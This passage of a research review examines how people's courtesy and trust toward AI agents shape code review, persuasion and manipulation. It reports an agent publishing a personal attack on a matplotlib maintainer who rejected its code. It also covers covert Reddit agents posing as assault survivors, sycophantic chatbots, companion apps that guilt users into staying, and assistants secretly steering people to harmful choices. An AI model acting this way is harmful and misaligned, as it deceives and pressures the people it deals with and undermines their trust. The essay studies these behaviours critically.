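The East Asian names were meant to suggest that English was the freelancer's second language. The result is relevant to second-language writers, but it measures reactions to a name and a face, not to second-language prose. Jakesch and colleagues found that people were slightly more likely to attribute a profile to AI if it had grammatical errors, although such profiles were more likely to be human. Other readers treat formal, polished English as a sign of AI. A second-language writer could therefore attract suspicion by making mistakes or by carefully removing them.

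Changing their writing style does little to protect people from being mistaken for an AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared 1,999 pairs of texts, one by a writer who had seen a warning about AI detection and one by a writer who had not. They picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, four points better than chance. Someone accused of being an AI may do better to point to a long posting history or to drafts, though a newcomer has no posting history.

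## Whether courtesy and trust go together: evidence from open-source code review

Many agents in open-source projects submit code openly as agents, so reviewers know which contributors are machines. That makes code review a good place to find out whether people who are courteous to an agent also rely on it. A reviewer reads a pull request, asks for changes, and merges it (accepts it into the project) or closes it. The comments are public, so researchers can study their tone. They can also measure the quality of the code and see whether the project accepted it.

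Reviewers can't examine everything thoroughly, so where they spend their time is some evidence of whom they trust. But a merge doesn't prove that the reviewer relied on the contributor, because the reviewer may have checked every line first.

### The exchange between contributors and reviewers

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as an implicit social contract in which contributors make a change easy to review, for instance by keeping it small and explaining why the project needs it. In return, reviewers give the change their attention and often teach the contributor.

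Reviewers rarely see a contributor's effort, so they infer it. A clear description used to be fairly good evidence that the contributor understood the change, because someone who didn't would have struggled to write one. A language model can now write a fluent description in seconds. That description may well be accurate, but it no longer shows that a person understands the code or will fix it when it breaks.

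GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, argues in *The cost of saying yes has changed* that code now takes less effort to produce, but no less to understand, review and own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change takes three hours to write and one hour to review. Someone who contributes for six hours a week then needs two hours of a reviewer's time. If an agent cuts the writing to ten minutes per change, the same six hours produce 36 changes, which take 36 hours to review. One reviewer surveyed by Rahman and colleagues called it unfair when AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

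Reviewers also gain less from teaching an agent than from teaching a person. A newcomer who learns from a review may return with better work and eventually review other people's code, whereas an agent may start its next session with no memory of the comment. Teams can address this with their own agents. One respondent's team updates its AI's instruction file whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change in the code. But a volunteer who corrects a stranger's agent can't ensure that the agent or its operator saves the lesson.

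### Less anger, more repeated code

Huang, Chen and colleagues (*More Code, Less Reuse*, 2026) compared reviewers' reactions to agents and to people. They took 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' contributions with human ones for comparison. After removing comments by bots, they used a language model to score the rest for six emotions and neutrality.

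Most comments on both agents' and people's work were neutral. Comments on agents' work showed more joy and less anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They also showed more sadness, which doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' summary that reviewers were more "neutral or positive" towards agents. The researchers report no significance test for the emotions, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

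They then looked for repeated code in 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI. Developers try to keep each piece of logic in one place. If a project already has a function that checks email addresses and an agent writes another, someone who later fixes a bug in one may not know the other exists.

Ordinary tools miss such repeats when the wording differs. Huang and colleagues therefore used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that functions with similar jobs get similar vectors. They gave each pull request this score:

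max over new functions *f* of [ max over existing functions *g* of cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*)) ]

Here **v**(*f*) is the vector for *f*, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches in the project score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the pull request scores 0.9. The researchers tried to exclude functions that had only been moved or renamed.

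Agents' pull requests scored 0.287 on average and people's 0.153, a significant difference (*p* < 0.001). Because the score uses the highest match, a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a close match than one that adds a single function. If agents add more functions at a time, that could account for part of the gap.

Huang and colleagues suggest that reviewers "may lower their vigilance" because agents' code looks plausible and often passes its tests. If they're right, a friendly review would be a warning sign that the reviewer relied too much on the agent.

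The study doesn't directly test whether courtesy and trust go together. The emotion scores cover all the Python projects, but the redundancy scores cover only crewAI. The study also doesn't report whether the pull requests with the most repetition drew the friendliest comments. Reviewers may have noticed repeated code and calmly asked for a fix.

The emotion model is another weakness, because its developer trained it on general English. It might label technical remarks such as "kill the process" or "this error is fatal" as anger or fear. Such mistakes would also affect comments on people's code, so they would distort the comparison only if reviewers word their comments to agents differently.

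Courtesy and trust probably go together. Duma and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that people involved in reviewing AI pull requests are often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its work. An instruction such as "rename this variable and run the tests again" sounds neutral, but the person who writes it may be checking the code closely.

Reviewers may also feel less anger at a bot, as players did in the trust game that Oda and colleagues cite. They could then notice every fault in an agent's code and stay calm. But this wouldn't explain the extra joy.

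Other studies that Rahman and colleagues summarise give little sign that people are inattentive when they do review agents' code. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. This could mean that they checked the AI code more closely, or just that it was worse. Haider and Zimmermann found that reviewers of agents' work often raised refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and a common reason to refactor is to remove repetition. But Duma and colleagues also found that many AI pull requests receive no review, and a project that merges those is relying on the agent regardless of how courteous its reviewers are.

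Researchers could run a better test by hiding the same flaw in matched pull requests. They could vary whether the author appears to be an agent and how friendly the author's messages are, then record the reviewers' tone and whether they find the flaw.

### Friendly comments and accepted code

If courtesy and acceptance went together, the agents that received the kindest comments should have had the most code merged. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev, studying 33,596 pull requests by five agents. They judged tone with a model tuned on software text, which should handle technical language better than the one Huang and colleagues used.

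| Agent | Merged | Median hours to merge or closure | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 | Little engagement |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 | Largest share of negative comments |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 | Longest comments, largest share of positive ones |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 | Little engagement |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 | Most comments per pull request, mostly neutral |

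Cursor drew the most criticism, even though its descriptions were relatively polite, as measured by phrases such as "please" and "happy to". It still had the second-highest merge rate. Watanabe and colleagues observe that negative comments are often about presentation, and they warn against treating tone as a sign of acceptance or quality. However, five agents are too few to establish a pattern, and developers may give them tasks of different difficulty.

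Half of the completed Codex pull requests were decided in little more than a minute. That leaves no time for a careful review after submission, though the person who merged the code may have read it beforehand. Human reviewers gave feedback on only 7,408 of all the pull requests, or 22%. Someone who merges code without reading it has little reason to comment on it, so studies of tone probably miss many of the people who rely on agents most.

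### Less teaching and more demand for proof

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78.2% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without asking for more explanation, assuming that the automated tests passed, first for human work and then for AI work.

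| Kind of change | Likely to accept from a human | Likely to accept from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

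The largest gap is for refactoring, where reviewers depend heavily on the author's word. Reviewers can usually see that a simple cleanup is harmless, and most want security code explained no matter who wrote it. But automated tests may not reveal that a refactor has changed how the program behaves. About half the respondents would accept a person's claim that the behavior is unchanged, while only a fifth would accept the same claim about AI work.

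The order and wording of the questions probably exaggerate these gaps. The question about human work always came first, which invited a contrast, and the question about AI work put more emphasis on human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone. What respondents say they would accept may also differ from what they merge when they are busy.

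In 27.7% of 195 substantive answers about how communication had changed, reviewers described a shift from mentoring to a more direct, transactional style. One respondent said that reviewing people's work takes empathy and explanation "so the author learns", but that with AI "I can be totally blunt". In 60.0% of the answers, reviewers described asking for tests, logs or other proof that the code works.

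This is compatible with the lower anger that Huang and colleagues found. A comment like "Add a test for empty input" is blunt and teaches nothing, but it isn't angry. Together, the two studies suggest that reviewers often treat an agent's pull request as an object to inspect, which makes them both less angry and less generous.

The survey is harder to reconcile with the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, in which people withheld kindness from machines much more than they withheld reliance. Reviewers in the survey report withholding both. This may be because the experiments compared agents and humans who performed equally well, while reviewers may expect worse code from AI and may have to maintain whatever they accept.

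### What earns a reviewer's effort

Most respondents don't refuse AI work outright, but they set conditions before reviewing it in detail. The most common is that the tests must pass first (66.5%), followed by a clear description of the change and its purpose (56.9%). Evidence that a known human will maintain the code matters to 41.8%. Only 19.2% said they use the same criteria whoever the author is.

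When asked what makes them postpone or skip an AI pull request, 64.9% of respondents chose a vague or generic AI-written description. About half chose a very large change that the contributor hadn't split up, and a similar share chose missing tests for changed behaviour. These faults leave the reviewer with work that the contributor could have done.

Of the 128 respondents who gave usable answers about reviewing work with much or little human effort behind it, 57.0% said that visible effort made them more willing to give time or detailed feedback. One wrote, "If they show that care, I will show similar care." When code seemed to come straight from a prompt, 45.3% described a review closer to an audit. A smaller group (17.2%) thought that only quality and ownership should matter, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

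Respondents also valued courtesy. When judging newcomers who submit AI work, 82.4% said that a professional response to feedback strongly influences whether they find the contributor credible, slightly more than said the same of evidence of testing (81.2%) and far more than of an active GitHub profile (23.4%). Rahman and colleagues argue that responding well to feedback is hard without understanding the change. That argument is weaker for current agents, which can answer politely and at length with no person following the discussion. Evidence the reviewer can check, such as a test that failed before the change and passes after it, is harder to fake.

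Reviewers' caution may harm human beginners. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study of 294 projects in which Afroz and colleagues found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than they estimated it would otherwise have been. Some of that drop could come from poor AI submissions that deserved rejection. The rest would come from reviewers judging people's work more strictly than they would have a few years earlier.

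### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, was courteous to an agent that had publicly attacked him, and still refused its code. He had found a possible speed improvement and written it up as a "good first issue", a small task for beginners. In his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that the write-up and measurements took him longer than making the change would have. He wanted a newcomer to learn from doing it.

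On 10 February an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the change, with benchmarks suggesting a speed gain of about 36%, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for autonomous agents, and did little to hide that it was one. Shambaugh closed the pull request because the project had reserved the task for people. Mossdorf's *WTF* reports that he referred to the agent's website when he closed it.

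The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long. According to DeepakNess, another blogger, it compared the agent's 36% gain with a 25% gain of Shambaugh's and called him insecure. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed its next steps, which included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", appealing to other maintainers, and recording future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

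The maintainers answered in the original thread. One explained why the project keeps some tasks for new contributors. Shambaugh wrote that people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other, and added, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same."

He was also firm, calling the attack "wholly inappropriate". He wrote that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off for now to see how the situation developed. He told the agent how to question a decision properly and asked agents to stop lobbying the project about its AI policy. He also wrote that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct.

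The agent then published an apology that began "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer", according to the copy stored by Longterm Wiki. The agent also promised to apologise on the pull request and to do better at reading projects' policies before contributing. The maintainers locked the thread after the dispute had spread across the internet.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator described sending the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

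The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let people or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be an asshole. The operator doesn't know when some of the combative lines were added to the file, which the agent could edit.

Nobody has verified this version of events. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity on the agent's account, with the attack appearing eight hours in.

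### What the courteous reply achieved

The agent apologised after Shambaugh's reply, but his courtesy may not have caused the apology. Other people were criticising the agent at the same time, and its operator reports telling it "you should act more professional" after it passed on the negative feedback. A language model's output depends on the text it receives, so any of these messages could have prompted the apology.

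After the apology, Shambaugh found no further attacks, but the original post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Only the agent's operator could switch it off, and nobody in the thread knew who that was. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account later became inactive.

Courtesy may have had more effect on the people who were watching. Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than where they had read his account or the full thread. Readers of the thread saw a calm explanation next to a personal attack, which may have won some of them over. But they also had more of the facts, so his tone can't fully explain the difference.

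Shambaugh was courteous to the agent but did not rely on it. He gave it an explanation and a second chance to behave well, but he kept the pull request closed. In further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so the code would have failed on its merits too. One reader objected that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on those grounds. That would have been simpler, but the maintainers reached that view only after he had closed the pull request.

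The reply was also long, and Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting the first of his blog posts. A new kind of conflict with a large audience could justify that much work, but a maintainer who receives dozens of pull requests from agents can't do the same for each one.

The clearest case of misplaced reliance in the affair involved no courtesy towards an agent. The news site Ars Technica published an article on the dispute with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, so he suspected that a chatbot had invented them. The site admitted that the quotations came from AI and took the article down, and its reporter apologised and accepted responsibility. Readers therefore knew who was responsible for the false quotations, but the person who had deployed MJ Rathbun remained anonymous.

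## Whether courtesy and trust make people easier to manipulate

Shambaugh stayed polite to the matplotlib agent and still kept its code out of the project. Doing both may be harder when an operator has designed an agent to take advantage of politeness. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes persuasion, which relies on open argument, from manipulation, which covertly influences people to serve a hidden aim, often by exploiting their biases or emotions.

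An agent could try to exploit several ordinary social responses. People like to return favours and confidences, they dislike being rude, they warm to those who agree with them, and they usually believe what strangers say about themselves. But AI can also change minds with arguments, true or false, that might work as well in a leaflet, where there is no social exchange. To show that a social response made people easier to persuade, an experiment has to vary that response while keeping the request and the reasons for it the same. Most experiments with AI vary several things at once.

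### Returning a favour or a confidence

Fogg and Nass came closest to isolating reciprocity, because their participants did more work for the computer that had helped them than for an identical one, though the extra work took less than a minute. Oda and colleagues gave Reddit users an unrequested award, and many sent thanks, but the awards didn't lead recipients to post more. Nobody then asked the recipients for anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gift makes a later request harder to refuse.

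In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could use reciprocity to draw out personal details. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of four kinds of chatbot. The first was an ordinary chatbot, the second openly asked for personal details, and the third gave a useful answer before it asked. The fourth, the reciprocal chatbot, offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants learned the study's real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

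The reciprocal chatbot drew out more information than the ordinary one, but less than the direct chatbot or the one that answered first. Its advantage was that people trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and rarely lied to it. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants in a sample had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct chatbot or the one that answered first, and only four had talked to the reciprocal one. The totals for information collected include false details, so blunt questions may have produced less true information than the totals suggest.

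The reciprocal chatbot may have lowered people's guard for reasons other than reciprocity. It also asked more relevant questions, and a promise of confidentiality is a reason to talk even when it is false. A few participants found its stories inauthentic, but none complained about its supportive manner, so sympathy may have mattered more than the exchange of confidences. Conversation itself also seems to have had a large effect. More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three prying chatbots disclosed something, compared with 24% of those who received a form asking for the same kind of information.

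These were private chats. Forum members may be more careful when everyone can read their answers, though an agent can also send private messages.

### Reluctance to be rude

Goffman's street salesmen profited from customers who bought something to avoid a scene. A companion app, which offers an artificial friend or partner, can create a similar scene when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user and send 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps. Five of the apps answered 37% of the goodbyes they received with an emotional appeal, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never made such appeals, so developers can evidently avoid them.

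The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and say goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain goodbye or with one of five appeals taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table covers a sample of people who wrote back after an appeal.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Share of replies that were polite |
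|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | Not assessed |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 22% |
| Pretending to hold the person back | 1.6 | 63 | 44% |
| Demand for an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 39% |
| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 55% |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.9 | 42 | 54% |

Many people were courteous even to a pushy companion. One participant, whom Jessie had pretended to grab by the arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". But courtesy is a poor explanation for why people stayed longer, because the two appeals that drew the most courtesy kept people for the shortest time, and the hint, which drew the least, kept them longest. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the hint's effect, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages people sent after each of the five appeals. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither effect.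 Three-quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, so courtesy may account for little more than a parting message or two.

De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether people felt it would be rude to leave. Their comparison is also flawed because every appeal invites a reply, unlike a plain goodbye. A pop-up notice that promised "one more thing" might keep people there just as well. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship.

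People resented some of these appeals more than others. In another experiment, with 1,137 people, the pleading and the restraint made participants more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint, which had held people longest, had no significant effect on either.

Spending another minute with a chatbot does little harm. In a software project, an agent that kept asking questions could use up a volunteer's evening, but these experiments don't show whether maintainers would find it hard to stop answering.

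### Trusting whoever agrees

The evidence on flattery is stronger. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments whose plans they had published beforehand. In one, 804 people read about a personal conflict and an AI's response to it, and answered as if they were the person in the story. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The AI either took the person's side or did not.

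On seven-point scales, people who got the agreeable AI rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.0 points in the written cases and 1.0 in the live chats. They were less willing to make amends, by 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. They also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more eager to use it again. The research later appeared in the journal *Science* with more than 2,400 participants and the same pattern, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

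The written cases came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants therefore trusted the AI whose advice was worse by the community's standard more than the other AI, a clear example of misplaced trust. But someone who is told they did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise, whether or not they like the adviser. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the written responses sounded human-like or machine-like, and the effects held for both styles, so agreement seems to matter more than a human manner. The study compared the two AIs only with each other, so some of the gap may be due to the less agreeable one improving people's judgment.

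Too much flattery can make people suspicious. In a study reported in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Yuan Sun and Ting Wang had people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Some of the chatbots shifted their opinions towards the user's, and some paid compliments. Participants grew sceptical of a chatbot that did both. When a chatbot shifted its opinions in a neutral tone, they noticed the shift less and often found the chatbot more authentic. E. J. Lee had earlier found similar suspicion of flattering computers, which disappeared when people were distracted. A forum member who watches only for gushing praise could therefore miss an agent that shifts its opinions to match other members' without complimenting them.

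### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post opinions they accept may be flawed and invite counterarguments. They can award a "delta" to anyone whose argument convinces them. Ho (2025) reported that the forum had 3.8 million members and banned undisclosed AI. Its debates depend on good faith, because members can rarely check what strangers say about their own lives.

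Researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert agents there from November 2024 to March 2025. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model chose one, and an account posted it after a random delay. One version of the agents was generic, and another had learned from comments that had won deltas. A third used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by software from their earlier posts.

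Many of the accounts used false identities. According to The Decoder, one posed as a male survivor of sexual assault and another as a former surrogate mother who opposed a ban on paid surrogacy. Others posed as doctors, lawyers, veterans or members of ethnic minorities. The researchers say they reviewed every comment by hand for problematic content. They falsely told the models that the forum's users had given informed consent.

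The agents posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. The researchers reported success rates of 18% for the personalised version and 17% for the generic one, compared with about 3% for people. Even the least successful version reportedly did three times as well as people, or about 9%. The overall rate can't be lower than the rate for every version, so the reported rates must leave out some of the comments.

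The comparison with people is also rough. The researchers did not randomly assign people and agents to the same posts, and they compared people's comments, including quick remarks, with agent replies chosen as the best of 16 drafts. Some of the posters who gave deltas may not have been human. Deltas are also public, and some posters may award one partly to thank a stranger for a long and careful reply.

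The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the false identities, which would have required some agents to make the same arguments without the invented lives. The personalised and generic versions had nearly the same results, which suggests that guessing a poster's age or politics added little. This is weaker evidence about the false identities, because the public archive doesn't record which version wrote which comment.

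### How people responded to the experiment

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the agents on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", filed a complaint with the university and asked for an apology. They also argued that the researchers had added personalisation without a new ethical review. Reddit suspended the accounts. Its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

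The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that society needed to know how persuasive such agents could be. The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received a warning, as described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university's ethics committee judged the harm to be minor and did not ask the researchers to withhold the results, but they later decided not to publish them.

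The committee may be right that few individuals suffered much. The damage to the forum is harder to measure, because members who learn that a program wrote a survivor's story have reason to doubt the next survivor. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same kind of persuasion in a simulation of the forum. Researchers can't learn from a simulation how unsuspecting members behave, but they also can't get those members' consent in advance.

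### What the released comments contain

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, which moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them, the agent claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which no agent has, while only 4% cited formal training or qualifications. Most of the deception therefore took the form of ordinary anecdotes, so asking doctors and lawyers to prove their credentials would have caught little of it.

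The agents won people over even though 93% of their comments expressed some form of disagreement, which is expected in a forum for argument. In 73% of comments, they also conceded a point or found common ground. About three-quarters of comments cited an outside source such as a law or a report, whereas earlier studies of human comments on the forum had found that most made no appeal to authority.

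That contrast is suggestive, but those studies covered other threads, so differences in subject could explain part of it. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked only samples. They also did not examine whether comments with invented experiences won more deltas, so their analysis shows that the agents lied often but not that the lies changed people's minds.

### Persuasion through sheer quantity of claims

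Other experiments suggest that AI can persuade people without relying much on their courtesy. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. On political questions, the AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point agreement scale, although the debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

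The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching. People rated the slower AI as more human-like, yet it changed their opinions less. The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

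False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. People were vulnerable because they believed claims they had not checked, and someone who does that is no safer for being curt instead of polite.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to give money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 12 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so liking the AI may have contributed. But they rated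 it higher on every quality the researchers asked about, perhaps just because it had convinced them.

Sabour and colleagues tested social tactics more directly. They gave 233 people imaginary choices about purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. An AI assistant then helped them choose. Some people had a neutral assistant, some had one secretly instructed to promote a harmful option, and the rest had one with the same secret instruction plus a set of psychological tactics to use, such as charm and guilt.

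For personal problems, people switched to a harmful option in 13% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42% with the assistant that had only a hidden aim, and 42% with the one that also used the tactics. For purchases, the rates were 28%, 61% and 60%. The tactics may have made people more suspicious about purchases, where 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant used them, compared with 13% when it had only the hidden aim.

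The experiment had roughly 39 people for each combination of assistant and subject, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the tactics. Assistants that weren't given the list could also have been charming anyway. Still, most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful, and it was apparently enough that people assumed an assistant was on their side.

Conversation itself may add little to an AI's persuasiveness. Argyle (2025) found that political messages from AI changed attitudes, but tailoring them to the reader or letting people interact with the AI was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. People can also trust an AI because it is a machine. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from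 an AI.

### Covert argument in everyday conversations

When researchers set up a conversation, they can guarantee that people hear the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that guarantee. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants had a chatbot that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used an unaltered chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

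The covert arguments were far less effective than the open conversation. They moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert arguments would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21.

One reason is that 40% of the people with the altered chatbot never encountered the subject. The researchers estimated the effect on those who did hear the arguments by dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people reached. That gives 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

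Velez and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether trust makes people easier to influence. The covert arguments moved people who already trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). The covert arguments also made people slightly more likely to see the chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it.

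These results are reassuring about a chatbot used for recipes and spreadsheets, but less so about a debate forum. On r/ChangeMyView, people raise the subject themselves and ask strangers to argue with them, so an agent doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. The covert comments there had a median length of 226 words, much closer in length to the open conversation than to the passing remarks. The voters also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, whereas the forum's members had no such warning.

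Repeated contact might also matter, because the effect of a single conversation fades and an agent that belongs to a community can return to the same argument every week. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

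### Which social responses leave people open to manipulation

The best-supported danger is that an AI can gain people's trust by agreeing with them. In randomised experiments, people trusted an AI more when it took their side, and they became surer that they were right. However, those experiments used private chats. In a public thread, other members may object when an agent flatters someone, although several agents could also support one another.

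Shared confidences and invented identities plausibly lower people's guard, but researchers have not yet separated the effect of either from the effects of the other things the AI did. The evidence is weakest that reluctance to be rude makes people easier to manipulate. People who are trying to leave reply politely because they don't want to be rude, but curiosity does more to keep them there.

Evidence from real communities is even more limited. The r/ChangeMyView experiment suggests that covert agents can change minds in a forum, but it doesn't show whether members' good faith made them easier to persuade. None of these researchers asked people to be more or less courteous and then measured how easily an agent misled them. For now, there is much better reason to check an agent's claims than to stop being polite to it.

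## Whether labels and less human-like design correct the response

A visible label might lead people to check an agent's claims without giving them a reason to be rude. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the EU requires AI systems to identify themselves so that people can make informed decisions, avoid relying on them too much and calibrate their trust. Another remedy is to remove some of the cues that prompt people to treat a machine as a person, such as a human name, a portrait or a chatty manner.

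Both remedies assume that people rely on agents partly because agents seem human. If people mainly respond to an agent's arguments, a label or a colder manner could change how they feel about the agent without changing what they believe or do.

### Labels and persuasion

The most direct test is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support, from 0 to 100, for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They then read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of the policy and rated their support again. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

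The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but support rose by almost the same amount with the label as without one. The difference was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label could plausibly have removed about a sixth of the messages' effect, but not most of it. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people found the message or how willing they were to share it. Among older participants, however, the AI-labelled message raised support by about three points less than the same message labelled as coming from a human expert.

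The label in this experiment described the AI as an expert, which Reddit's plain "App" tag does not. The messages also relied on evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to weaken messages more when they try to sound personal and human. That would matter on a forum such as r/ChangeMyView, where the covert agents often told personal stories.

Other studies find that labels do affect what people think of the content or its source. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels made people rate content as less accurate but had little effect on their interest in it or their support for its arguments. The literature survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but their opinion of its advice and their intention to use or share it did not change.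 It also reports that people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, though people may still change their minds after reading an argument they rate as unpersuasive.

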